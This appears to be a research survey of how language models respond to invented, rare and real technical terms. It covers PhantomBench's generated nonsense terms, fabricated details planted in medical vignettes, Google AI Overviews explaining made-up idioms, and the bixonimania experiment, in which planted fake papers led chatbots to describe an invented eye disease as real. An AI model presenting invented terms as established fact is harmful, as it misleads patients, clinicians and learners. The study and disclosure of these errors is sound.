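AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, tests whether models decline questions that nobody could answer as asked. Its 20 datasets include questions that rest on a false premise, leave out necessary information or concern something still unknown. The researchers tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at declining. Further training to improve reasoning made models 24% worse at declining on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects that training focused on.

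This result is from models of early 2025. GPT-6 Astra, a much later thinking model, had a far lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience than its predecessor, so thinking models don't necessarily guess more with each generation. The two tests also measure different abilities. A model can notice that a mathematics problem is missing a number by reading it carefully. To decline a question about an obscure doctrine correctly, it needs some signal about whether it has learned the doctrine, because the question itself doesn't reveal this. AbstentionBench's questions with false premises come closest to a user asking about a term that doesn't exist.

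### Hard questions are not always about rare facts

AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA do not record how often each fact appears in training text. Both selected questions partly because models got them wrong, and a model can get a question wrong for reasons other than rarity. One example in AA-Omniscience's grading instructions asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The answer is Carl Ginet, but Alvin Goldman made it famous. A model that named Goldman would be wrong about a well-known idea, probably because the texts that discuss it mention Goldman more often.

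Other errors result from strict marking. Under the same instructions, "1.5" is incorrect when the right software version is "1.5.0", so that answer adds to the hallucination rate. Recent information explains few of the errors, at least in the original set, where fewer than 2% of questions concern information first published in 2025.

Without frequency labels, an overall rate can't show whether a model declines the right questions. Two models with the same accuracy and hallucination rate could perform very differently on rare terms if one declined mostly obscure questions and the other declined at random. Researchers could add these labels by counting how often the answers to the public questions appear in an open corpus, as Kandpal and colleagues did for older question sets. The questions are also all in English, and many come from American and British sources, so the scores may not hold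 for terms from other legal systems or languages.

Definitions raise a further problem because a model can give part of one and abstain on the rest. For example, it could correctly explain that a small claim is a minor lawsuit but answer "I don't know" for the maximum sum in a particular jurisdiction. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" leave out such responses. AA-Omniscience has a category for partially correct answers but gives them no points, the same as abstentions. Training a model only to maximize that score would therefore not reward it for giving a partial definition instead of abstaining.

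## Tests and incidents involving terms that do not exist

Hallucinations about invented terms are easy to identify without an answer key, because any definition a model presents as established is wrong. AbstentionBench's questions with false premises rely on the same idea. Other researchers have built whole tests around invented terms, and users have found the same kind of error in ordinary products.

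### How PhantomBench builds its terms

Jung and Gonen built *PhantomBench* from 62,411 invented concepts. The paper's table lists 36,901 terms and 25,510 names of events, creative works and places (the text misprints the second number as 25,890). More than four in five of the terms come from medical vocabulary, and the rest from science and law.

Software builds the nonexistent terms from a list of real ones. It collects the words in the list and makes extra words by joining the start of one to the end of another, cutting at a common prefix or suffix where it can, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words of a real term with words from this pool, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". Other results include "pericline circuit", "hemophilia lymphoma" and the mock-legal "contempt bonis". To make a name, the software attaches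 a less common word to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner".

Jung and Gonen kept only phrases with no match in Dolma's 2.3 trillion tokens. An exact search would still miss a phrase that appears there in another form, for example with a hyphen.

Two people rated samples of the invented concepts and of rare real ones for plausibility and specificity. Their ratings of invented and real terms did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence that the two are alike, because the comparison included only ten real terms and the raters hardly agreed on plausibility (a kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). They rated the invented names as less specific than the real ones, with averages of 2.6 and 3.6 on a five-point scale.

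The test asks four questions about each concept: whether it exists, what it means, and what date and place are associated with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also one of the models tested, judges whether each response abstains. Any response that doesn't abstain counts as a hallucination. On a sample of 120 responses, this judge agreed with four human annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another.

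### Asking what a term means and whether it exists

Jung and Gonen ran the full test on six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. On average, the models fabricated an answer to 33.4% of questions about a concept's meaning, but treated the concept as real in only 16.2% of responses to questions about its existence. Without Gemma 3 12B, these averages would be about 23% and 10%. Across all four questions, the hallucination rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

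More models answered questions about a subset of 1,060 terms. The table gives the share of responses that did not abstain.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6% | 11% | 6% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7% | 28% | 5% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% | 21% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |
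| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 32% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low effort) | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9% | 67% | 43% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

Every model in the table hallucinated more often when asked what a term meant than when asked whether it existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were 35% and 3%. A user who doubts a term might therefore do better to ask first whether it exists. This would not have helped with names, which Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong about 29% of the time on both questions.

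Jung and Gonen suggest that models fabricate more when a question's wording assumes that the term exists, but this can't be the only reason some questions lead to more fabrication than others. Asking when a term originated also assumes that it exists, yet Llama 3.1 8B invented a date for only 1% of the terms, while it confirmed the existence of 14%. Three other models in the table also did slightly better on dates than on existence. Jung and Gonen add that dates and places allow a narrower range of answers than meanings do. Models also had more trouble with questions about a term's etymology, its uses and its relation to other terms, which allow a similarly wide range of answers.

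A model can often assemble a meaning from the words of a term, which it can't do with a date. *PhantomBench* includes "levamisole dermatitis", for example. Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a doctor could reasonably read the phrase as skin inflammation caused by the drug. The test's rules count this reading as an abstention if the model offers it as a guess, and as a hallucination if the model presents it as an established definition. The distinction makes sense, because a user given an established definition would believe that doctors use the term. But the 33.4% therefore includes sensible readings that the model stated too confidently, as well as pure inventions.

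### Size, thinking and specialist training

Larger models were not reliably better at recognizing invented terms. Among five sizes of Qwen 3, the share of invented terms given a fabricated meaning fell from 23% at 1.7 billion parameters to 8% at 14 billion, then rose to 14% at 32 billion. When asked where an invented event or other named thing was located, the 32-billion version gave an answer 43% of the time, more often than the smallest version. Llama 3 fabricated meanings for 26% of terms at 8 billion parameters and 51% at 70 billion.

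The larger versions may have been worse at recognizing invented terms, or they may have abstained less on everything. Jung and Gonen measured abstention on real concepts for eight models, but not for these two large versions.

The two open thinking models, GPT-OSS 20B and DeepSeek-R1 32B, did well when asked whether a term exists but poorly on the other questions. The researchers did not test either model with thinking turned off, so the high fabrication rates could come from some other part of the models' training. More thinking did not seem to make GPT-OSS worse. It fabricated a meaning in 55% of the responses it finished at low effort and 41% at medium effort. At medium effort, it failed to finish about a fifth of its responses within the length limit, but even if all of those had contained fabrications, the rate would have been about 53%. For questions about dates, it finished only half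 of its responses, too few for a useful comparison.

Specialist training gave mixed results. The table shows the average over the four basic questions, with medical terms for the first two pairs and legal terms for the third.

| General model | Rate | Specialist version | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | MedGemma 4B | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | BioMistral 7B | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | SaulLM 7B | 90% |

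Specialist training teaches a model more real terms, which could help it notice an unfamiliar one. It also gives the model more practice at explaining terms and more material for a convincing explanation. These three pairs can't separate the two effects, and the specialist models' developers used different data and methods. A hospital or law firm still has reason to test a specialist model on invented terms before assuming it is safer.

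All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small. The Gemini 4 models had much lower hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience than most of their competitors, so *PhantomBench*'s percentages are not reliable estimates for the best models of late 2026.

### Errors in abstentions, and abstentions on real terms

Jung and Gonen found false information in 17% of the abstentions they checked by hand. In one of their sample responses, Qwen 3 8B correctly expresses doubt that there was a "Delta Air train crash", but then gives a story about a 2017 train derailment near Atlanta's airport that briefly grounded a Delta plane.

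The hallucination rate excludes false content in responses that abstain. Across the four questions, the six core models failed to abstain in about 25% of their responses. If 17% of their abstentions also contained false content, as in the hand-checked sample, the share of all responses with false content would be about 38%. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and covered several models and types of question.

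A model can also score well on *PhantomBench* by declining to answer too often, so Jung and Gonen asked about common concepts as well. Most models declined much more often on invented concepts than on common ones. However, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which had the lowest hallucination rates, also tended to decline more than the others on common concepts, so part of their advantage may come from a general tendency to decline.

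### Invented terms as a stand-in for rare ones

Testing a model on thousands of rare terms requires someone who knows what they all mean. Jung and Gonen propose using invented terms instead, if models behave similarly on both. To check, they asked eight models about roughly 2,200 rare concepts, each with at most 15 matches in Dolma, and 2,000 common ones. The eight were the six core models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OLMo-7B, which was trained on Dolma. The researchers calculated a separate abstention rate for each model on each of the four questions, once for terms and once for names, which gives 64 settings.

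Across those settings, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated more strongly with abstention rates on rare concepts (0.755) than with those on common concepts (0.322). Most models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts. On common concepts, models more often treated the concept as real but declined to give the requested detail, for example because a general idea has no particular place of origin.

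This is good evidence that these models treat rare and invented terms alike in deciding whether to answer. It is much weaker evidence of how often they are wrong about rare terms, because the analysis groups correct definitions with false ones, since neither is an abstention. Someone would have to grade the definitions to separate them, which is the work that using invented terms is meant to avoid.

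A correlation also doesn't depend on the level of the rates, so this one would still be 0.755 if each model had abstained half as often on rare concepts. The hallucination rate for invented terms is therefore not an estimate of the error rate for rare ones, even when the two rise and fall together.

The difference between 0.755 and 0.322 may also be partly a statistical effect. Many models rarely abstained on common concepts, and rates that vary little usually correlate more weakly with other measures. The 64 settings are not independent, because they come from only eight models, each of which may tend to abstain or to answer regardless of the setting.

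A more basic problem is that invented terms should become a worse stand-in for rare ones as models improve. An ideal model would define every rare term correctly and abstain on every invented one, so its behavior on invented terms could not be used to predict how it handles rare ones. The models in this comparison are far from that ideal, but Li's results show leading models recalling obscure facts that smaller models miss. The correlation needs to be rechecked on leading models before anyone relies on it for them.

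Invented terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry", are most useful for testing how a model responds to a term it has learned nothing about, since its training text is very unlikely to have explained them.

### Fabricated details in medical cases

The questions in *PhantomBench* are about the invented term itself. People may also mention a wrong term in passing while asking about something else, and the model then has to notice the error unprompted. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, using 300 short, physician-checked descriptions of imaginary patients. Each contained one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. HealthDay gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign".

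Six models produced 5,400 responses. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it elaborated on the fabricated detail, and they calculated rates as a share of all responses. Without a warning in the prompt, the models' rates ranged from 50% to 82%. Adding a short caution reduced the average from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable words instead of sampling among them, made no significant difference. The errors therefore don't come mainly from random variation in word choice, and in many of these cases the model's most probable response was to elaborate on the fabricated detail.

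*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on GPT-5, found that the model took up the fabrication in 65% of runs, which is worse than GPT-4o. With the caution in the prompt, its rate fell to 7.67%, far below GPT-4o's 23%. GPT-5 could evidently avoid most of these errors when warned but did not do so by default, which fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that training teaches models to answer when they could have declined.

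The caution may also make models reject rare terms that are real, which these percentages don't measure. All 300 descriptions contained a fabricated detail, so a model that rejected every unfamiliar term would have scored well. That model would be less useful to a doctor who orders a rare but real test. One could measure this effect by adding rare real tests and signs to the same descriptions and counting how often the model rejects them with and without the caution.

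*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested five models on 100 questions about orthodontics, with no search or other tools. Twenty questions were about something fabricated. Another 25 were realistic clinical questions with a fabricated detail, such as a non-existent bracket system listed among real ones. The other 55 contained nothing fabricated.

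The study counted 449 of the 500 responses (89.8%) as containing a hallucination, but this rate mostly reflects problems with citations and has little to do with invented terms. It includes every response with a citation that the researchers' software could not verify, and 78 of the 449 qualified only because a lookup had failed. Without those 78, the rate is 74.2%, still mostly because of citation problems.

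Allaf and Ozcan classed a response as clinically consequential if it could change how a clinician treats a patient, for example by describing a non-existent treatment protocol in detail. This happened in 60 of the 225 responses to questions containing something fabricated (27%) and in 5 of the 275 responses to the other questions (2%). Part of this gap comes from their scoring rules, which allowed a fabricated protocol to be detected only if the question contained something fabricated. That limitation doesn't affect comparisons among the questions with fabricated details, where embedding the detail in a realistic question made little difference. The rate was 25% for those questions and 29% when the fabricated detail was the subject of the question.

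The models also seldom expressed doubt. A software search for 36 kinds of hedging phrase found at least one in only 22% of the 225 responses. The share was highest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 42%, and lowest for Llama 3.3, at 9%. A search for set phrases is a crude way to detect doubt. Two people who coded a sample of 50 responses disagreed on whether 6 of them had failed to express doubt in response to a false premise.

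### Invented idioms in Google's AI Overviews

Google displays AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model, above its search results. In April 2025, users discovered that they could get an explanation of a made-up phrase by searching for it followed by the word "meaning". Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* describes the best-known example, "You can't lick a badger twice". The overview explained that you can't trick someone again after they have been tricked once.

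The software developer Simon Willison searched Google for the meaning of "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", a phrase he had just made up. Google's AI Overview called it a "saying" and said it meant that a harmless or well-intentioned person can't stop a large, destructive event.

Both explanations are reasonable guesses at what a speaker might mean. As with "levamisole dermatitis", the error is to present the phrase as one that people already use. A learner of English who had misheard an idiom could conclude that the misheard version is a real proverb.

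The overview explained the idiom even though Google's own search had produced direct evidence against it. Android Authority pointed out that the same page of results showed no match for the exact phrase. *PhantomBench* does not test this situation, because its models answer without a search engine. Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots abstain on the invented terms in their study, but it was evidently not enough in this product.

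### Bixonimania

The other well-known incident began as an experiment by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, who wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in language models' answers. In early 2024, she and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts about it and two papers on a preprint server, a website for research that other scientists have not yet reviewed.

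The papers contained obvious signs that they were fake. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*) that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser" and that the university and its city don't exist. According to the methods section, the whole paper is made up, and the acknowledgments include thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The server withdrew one of the two papers, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), on 10 April 2026 because its content was fabricated, almost two years after posting it.

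Chatbots have described bixonimania, an invented condition, as real. Smithsonian magazine, citing the journal Nature, reports three examples from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Some of the replies answered questions about bixonimania, and others answered questions that mentioned only discolored eyelids and blue light.

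These replies are evidence of more than one kind of error. Copilot's remark could fit almost any unfamiliar disease name, so a model could have produced it without having encountered the word "bixonimania". Gemini's mention of blue light matches the planted texts, which were probably its source. When a chatbot suggested the name to someone who had only described symptoms, the name must have come from the planted texts, because a model is very unlikely to produce it by chance.

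How the texts reached the chatbots is less clear. Osmanovic Thunström emphasizes training data, especially Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages from which developers take much of their text. But the paper named above was posted on 6 May 2024, after the April replies, so it can't be their source, though the blog posts or the other paper could be. Developers usually finish collecting training text months before they release a model, so chatbots more likely found such new pages through web search. Osmanovic Thunström also mentions that chatbots take in live information from the internet.

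The chatbots offered bixonimania as a diagnosis less readily than some headlines suggest. When Osmanovic Thunström described red eyelids in her tests, they first gave common explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light.

The obvious warnings may also have been easier for software to miss than for a person reading the whole paper. The abstract of *Bixonimania* (2024) reads like that of an ordinary trial, with fifty participants and an experimental group exposed to blue light for twelve hours a day over four weeks. The title mentions an "r-BS design", but the plainest warnings come later in the text, so a search system that passed only the title and abstract to a model would leave them out.

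After the team published its texts, bixonimania no longer counted as an invented term under *PhantomBench*'s definition, because an exact search would have found it. It had become a rare term whose few sources were all false. No accurate pages about it existed to counter them, whereas thousands exist for a real condition such as conjunctivitis.

The case also shows errors moving from the web into the scientific literature and back. A peer-reviewed article cited one of the fake papers and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this article made chatbots treat the condition as more credible. Tests that send isolated questions to a model could not have revealed this loop.

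### Why incidents give no rates

People hear about incidents like these because someone noticed a wrong answer and published it. Nobody recorded how many made-up idioms received no overview, or how many people asked a chatbot about sore eyes and got sensible advice, so these incidents do not show how common such errors are. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents and hazards, likewise records that the bixonimania case happened but not how often chatbots gave such answers.

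Companies change their products without notice, so a screenshot from April 2025 may not match what the same search produces a week later. To measure an error rate, researchers would have to choose a sample of phrases in advance, submit them all to the finished product within a short period, and count every response, including the correct ones.

Future tests would also need new phrases. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page, and many news articles explain that the saying "You can't lick a badger twice" was invented in 2025. A chatbot that correctly calls either one an invention may only be repeating that coverage. Jung and Gonen's software avoids this problem by generating new terms from any list of real ones. Researchers can then check whether the new terms appear in a recent copy of the web.

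## Tests on definitions and codes of real technical terms

Testing how accurately a model defines terms requires an answer key, which can't exist for invented terms because they have no correct definitions. For real terms, many technical fields have one in the form of a standard vocabulary or coding system. Researchers have used these to test whether models can judge a definition, write one, or recall a term's official code.

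### Judging definitions

Ejaz and colleagues made false versions of 4,618 definitions from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international vocabulary of software engineering. Their software made 2,678 of these by deleting a phrase, such as "of a neural network" from the definition of "hyperparameter", and the other 1,940 by swapping words for loosely related ones. For example, the standard defines an ontology as a "logical structure of the terms used to describe a domain of knowledge", and the false version replaces "terms" with "relation" and "knowledge" with "aspects".

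Five models, one of them both with and without thinking, then judged whether each definition was correct.

| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 74.6% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 33.2% | 96.1% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57.1% |
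| GPT-5.2 (no thinking) | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56.3% |

A judge that rejects every definition would average 50%, as would one that guesses at random. GPT-5.2 without thinking rejected the largest share of false definitions, but its average is only about 6 points above chance because it also rejected most of the correct ones.

Every model caught swapped words more often than deleted phrases. Opus 4.6 rejected 83% of the definitions with swapped words and 48% of those with a deletion, compared with 25% of the correct ones. The swaps may have been easier to detect because a phrase like "a domain of aspects" is odd English, which a model can reject for its wording alone, whatever "ontology" means. Some of the shortened definitions counted as false may be acceptable, because the software checked that they were grammatical and not too short, but did not check that they had become wrong.

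The low acceptance rates may also be due to the prompt rather than to poor knowledge. Models had to judge whether "this technical definition" was correct, but the prompt printed in the paper gives the definition without the term. If the models saw nothing else, they had to guess which term was being defined, and a strict model could reasonably reject the text for not defining anything precisely. Opus 4.6 accepted three-quarters of the correct definitions, so the prompt didn't force models to reject them. But without the term, a rejection isn't good evidence that a model doesn't know what the term means.

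Ejaz and colleagues read the models' explanations for 50 wrongful rejections from each model. For every model except GPT-5.2 with thinking, at least 86% of the rejections relied on a misreading or an invented fault. The explanations don't settle whether a model hallucinated about the term or guessed the wrong term, since either could produce these errors. GPT-5.2 with thinking more often made an accurate criticism but demanded more detail than the standard does.

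Models also accepted false definitions by filling in what was missing. The standard describes standby redundancy as "the use of redundant elements that are left inoperative until a failure occurs in ...". Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 with thinking both accepted a version without the last four words. GPT-5.2 explained that the spare element takes over when the primary one fails, which restored the missing information without noting that it was missing. A model that can define a term correctly can therefore still accept an incomplete definition of it.

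Ejaz and colleagues suggest that the thinking models' broader knowledge can hide such gaps. They found 78 false definitions that both thinking models accepted and at least one other model rejected. This is weak evidence because the other models also rejected most correct definitions, so they would often have rejected the false ones without noticing the gap.

The study has no measure of how common each term is, so it can't show whether models judge definitions of rare terms less accurately.

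### Writing definitions

Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak measured word frequency in *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026). They asked small open models, with 0.35 billion to 14 billion parameters, to define 429 uncommon English words, such as "pusillanimous" and "gasconade", in one sentence. Their software counted a definition as correct if it contained one of several accepted synonyms or phrases. At full precision, the models got between 62% and 94% right. The true figures are probably higher, because the software rejected some correct definitions that used other words. Mostly for this reason, a language model that graded all the definitions gave scores about 10 points higher on average.

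These words are uncommon in everyday English but not rare by the standards of training text. The typical one occurs about 220 times per billion words. If it is equally common in Dolma, it appears there hundreds of thousands of times, far above Jung and Gonen's cut-off of 15. The high scores therefore don't show that small models can define rare terms.

Singh and colleagues mainly studied quantization, which shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. This lets people run models on ordinary computers, but it can damage what the weights encode. At about 2.6 bits per weight, instead of 16, Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 44% of its correct definitions of uncommon words and 12% of its correct definitions of 100 common words. The loss on common words was not statistically significant.

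Even among the uncommon words, the models lost more definitions of the rarer ones. Of the words that Granite had defined correctly before compression, it could no longer define 57% of the rarest third and 37% of the least rare third. Six of the seven models with fewer than 2 billion parameters that the researchers compressed this far showed the same pattern. Most models with at least 3 billion parameters lost less than 15% of their definitions. The likely explanation is that small models store the meanings of rarer words less robustly. However, Singh and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues in which compressing larger models damaged facts about popular entities more than facts about obscure ones.

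Before compression, Granite correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. After compression, it no longer recognized the word and suggested that it might be a misspelling of "dire", which is the opposite of treating an invented term as real. When told to use "dirge" in a sentence, the compressed model wrote about taking "a dirge through Europe". Fluent use of a rare word is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned its meaning.

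Models do far worse on words that rarely appear in writing. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open models for standard German definitions of words from a 1966 dictionary of the dialect of Mainz, a German city. On 1,851 test words, the models averaged 4.2% correct, compared with 86.9% when they defined English dictionary words in English. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, got 6.3%, though its score could be slightly inflated because it also graded all the answers. The researchers checked 100 of its grades and found that all 50 "wrong" grades and 46 of the 50 "correct" grades were accurate.

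Some of the dialect words, such as "Bitzelwasser" (sparkling mineral water), are easy to guess from their parts. Others are misleading, such as "Aaweiderworschd", which ends in the local word for sausage but means a pickled cucumber. *Make Every Letter Count* (2025) found that nine models were best at matching Bavarian words with standard German ones when the two looked alike. Such resemblances evidently weren't enough for models to define most of the Mainz words.

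Bui and colleagues didn't count how often the words appear in training text, but dialects are mostly spoken, so the models probably had little written material to learn from. Their scoring also doesn't separate invented definitions from admissions of ignorance, so the 96% failure rate is not a hallucination rate, though the prompt did tell the models to produce a definition.

At the other extreme, *Towards Automated Lexicography* (2026) reports scores of at least 92.1 out of 100 on four criteria for machine-written definitions in a Japanese learner's dictionary. The definitions were also more precise than Wiktionary's. Learners' dictionaries mostly cover common words, so this result fits the others, but it doesn't show whether the same method would work for obscure vocabulary.

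Scores for written definitions also depend on what graders reward. *KoNeoBench* (2026), a test of newly coined Korean words, awards up to 10 points for meaning, fluency and factual accuracy combined. A fluent but wrong definition could earn some points, so a test of hallucination should report accuracy separately.

### Recalling codes

Codes are easier to grade than definitions because only one answer is correct. They also resemble the arbitrary facts in Kalai and Vempala's theorem. In the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard list of signs and symptoms of disease, the code for a seizure is HP:0001250.

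Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024), in *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, asked GPT-4 for the codes of thousands of biomedical terms. They then counted how often each term and each code appeared in PubMed Central, a large archive of research papers.

| Task | Average papers with the term | Average papers with the code | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPO term to code | 22,255 | 1 | 8% |
| Gene Ontology term (parts of a cell) to code | 72,887 | 17 | 33% |
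| Protein name to database number | 19,016 | 29 | 46% |
| Protein name to gene symbol | 19,026 | 11,366 | 95% |

The middle two percentages are calculated from the paper's counts of correct answers. The accuracies printed in the paper, 67% and 53%, appear to be the shares of wrong answers.

For the first three tasks, accuracy correlated with how often the code appeared (0.31 to 0.33) but much less with how often the term appeared (0.03 to 0.14). A model may have seen "seizure" in many documents, but it can learn the code only from the few that include it. This fits what Kandpal and colleagues found for rare pairs of names.

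Models almost never recall the codes of terms that nobody uses. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 18,988 Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) terms and 4,023 Gene Ontology terms. Curators had never used 40% of the HPO terms to describe a disease, and the models recalled the codes for only 0.3% of those. Of the Gene Ontology terms, 54% had never been used to describe a protein, and the models recalled the codes for 0.4% of those. The models' overall accuracy implies that they recalled about 15% of the codes for HPO terms in use and 36% to 39% for Gene Ontology terms in use. A term's length and its position in the ontology's hierarchy affected recall much less than whether it had been used.

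Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, used Google searches to estimate how many web pages contain both a term and its code, and sorted the terms into 50 groups by that number. Across the groups, the rank correlation between the number of pages and GPT-4's average accuracy was 0.98 for the Gene Ontology and 0.92 for ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. These correlations are much higher than those of Do and colleagues, partly because averaging over groups removes the differences between individual terms. The trend is very consistent, but that doesn't mean one can reliably predict whether a model knows a particular code.

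Accuracy also depends heavily on which terms researchers choose. GPT-4 got 13% right in Bombieri and colleagues' test on the whole Gene Ontology, but 33% on the 1,839 terms that Do and colleagues selected from it. GPT-4o got 18% on all the terms for parts of a cell. An average for "medical codes" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how common the chosen codes are.

Most of GPT-4's wrong codes were real codes for something else. Only 8% of its wrong Gene Ontology answers and 30% of its wrong ICD-10 answers were codes that don't exist, so software that checks only whether a code exists would miss most of the errors. When GPT-4 gave a wrong Gene Ontology code, the name for that code and the correct name shared about a third of their combined words on average. The three weaker models, but not GPT-4, tended to repeat the codes of frequently mentioned Gene Ontology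 terms, much as common facts displaced rarer ones in training experiments.

The prompts in these tests required the models to return only a code, which encouraged guessing, so the results don't show how often a model would abstain if given the choice. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Li's results suggest that the leading models of late 2026 would recall more codes, though probably not those that almost never appear in text.

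### Comparing the tasks

Genes have two kinds of code, a symbol and a number. The gene for tumor protein p53, for example, has the symbol TP53, which resembles its name, and the number HGNC:11998, which doesn't. *From memorization to generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave the correct symbol for 98.7% of gene names but the correct number for only 8.5%. Symbols are easier to guess, but they also appear far more often in research papers, with an average count of about 9,300 compared with 1 for the numbers.

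The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to see whether it could learn a general pattern. They trained a separate copy on 600 examples of each kind of code and tested it on those examples and 600 new ones. The table shows the share of answers that changed from wrong to right.

| Type of code | Examples used in training | New examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gene symbol | 19.5% | 8.2% |
| Gene Ontology code | 42.8% | 1.2% |
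| HPO code | 20.7% | 0.2% |
| Gene number | 1.2% | 0.5% |

The gain for gene symbols looks modest because the model already got 79.5% of them right before training. After training, it also gave wrong answers for 4.3% of the new symbols that it had previously got right. Still, gene symbols were the only case where training helped much on new examples, because a model can work out many symbols from the gene names. Arbitrary codes have to be memorized one by one, and the model learned the more widely used ones more easily.

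Most definitions probably fall between symbols and arbitrary codes in difficulty, since a model can partly guess them. Do and colleagues note that GPT-4 can write a detailed and accurate definition of a rare term but still invent its code. Low accuracy on codes therefore doesn't imply equally low accuracy on definitions. It better predicts accuracy on details that can't be guessed, such as the maximum sum allowed in a small claim.

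Accuracy also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-4o recalled 8.8% of HPO codes from their terms but none of the terms from their codes. For the Gene Ontology, it recalled 33.3% of codes and 17.0% of terms. Pericharla and colleagues suggest that papers usually give the term before the code, so models get more practice at predicting codes from terms. Bui and colleagues found a similar gap with ordinary English words. The models they tested defined 86.9% of the words correctly but produced the right word from a definition only 58.8% of the time. Part of that gap comes from stricter scoring, because a definition can be worded in many ways but only one particular word was accepted for each definition. For the Mainz dialect, the models produced the right word only 0.6% of the time, so they would be of little use to someone trying to recall a dialect word from its meaning.

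## Studies of whether a rare fact is missing or stored but not recalled

When a model gives a wrong code or definition for a rare term, its weights may lack the fact, or they may store it in a way that the model can't recall from that question. The model needs more training or a document to read if the fact is missing, but a different prompt or some thinking may be enough if it is stored. Researchers can't read a fact directly from a model's weights, so they test for it indirectly. Some give the model strong hints and check whether it can complete the fact, and others measure its internal activity while it processes an answer.

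### Testing encoding and recall separately

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used hints to study whether a fact is missing or stored but not recalled. They built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 Wikipedia facts with ten questions about each, and tested 13 models with and without thinking. They collected eight answers to every question from each model in each setting, more than 4 million in all.

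One of the facts is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test encoding, the researchers give the model the start of the Wikipedia article, which names the other three musicians and stops just before Paterson's name. In one version the model continues the sentence, and in another the same passage is followed by a question about the bassist, which the model answers. The passage resembles the model's training text, so it should help the model produce the fact if the weights encode it. A fact counts as encoded if most of the graded answers are correct in at least one version. The researchers always turn thinking off for this test, to keep the model from working out the answer.

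In the recall test, the model answers questions without the passage. Two direct questions, worded differently, ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with three people from Friends Again. The model has to get most of its answers right on each of these four questions. The other four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

The results place each fact in one of five profiles, which differ from model to model:

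| Profile | What a model does with the Love and Money fact |
|---|---|
| Encoding failure | It can't name Paterson from the passage, and it fails the recall test with and without thinking. |
| Recall failure | It names Paterson from the passage, but fails the recall test even with thinking. |
| Recall with thinking | It names Paterson from the passage, but passes the recall test only with thinking. |
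| Direct recall | It names Paterson from the passage and passes the recall test without thinking. |
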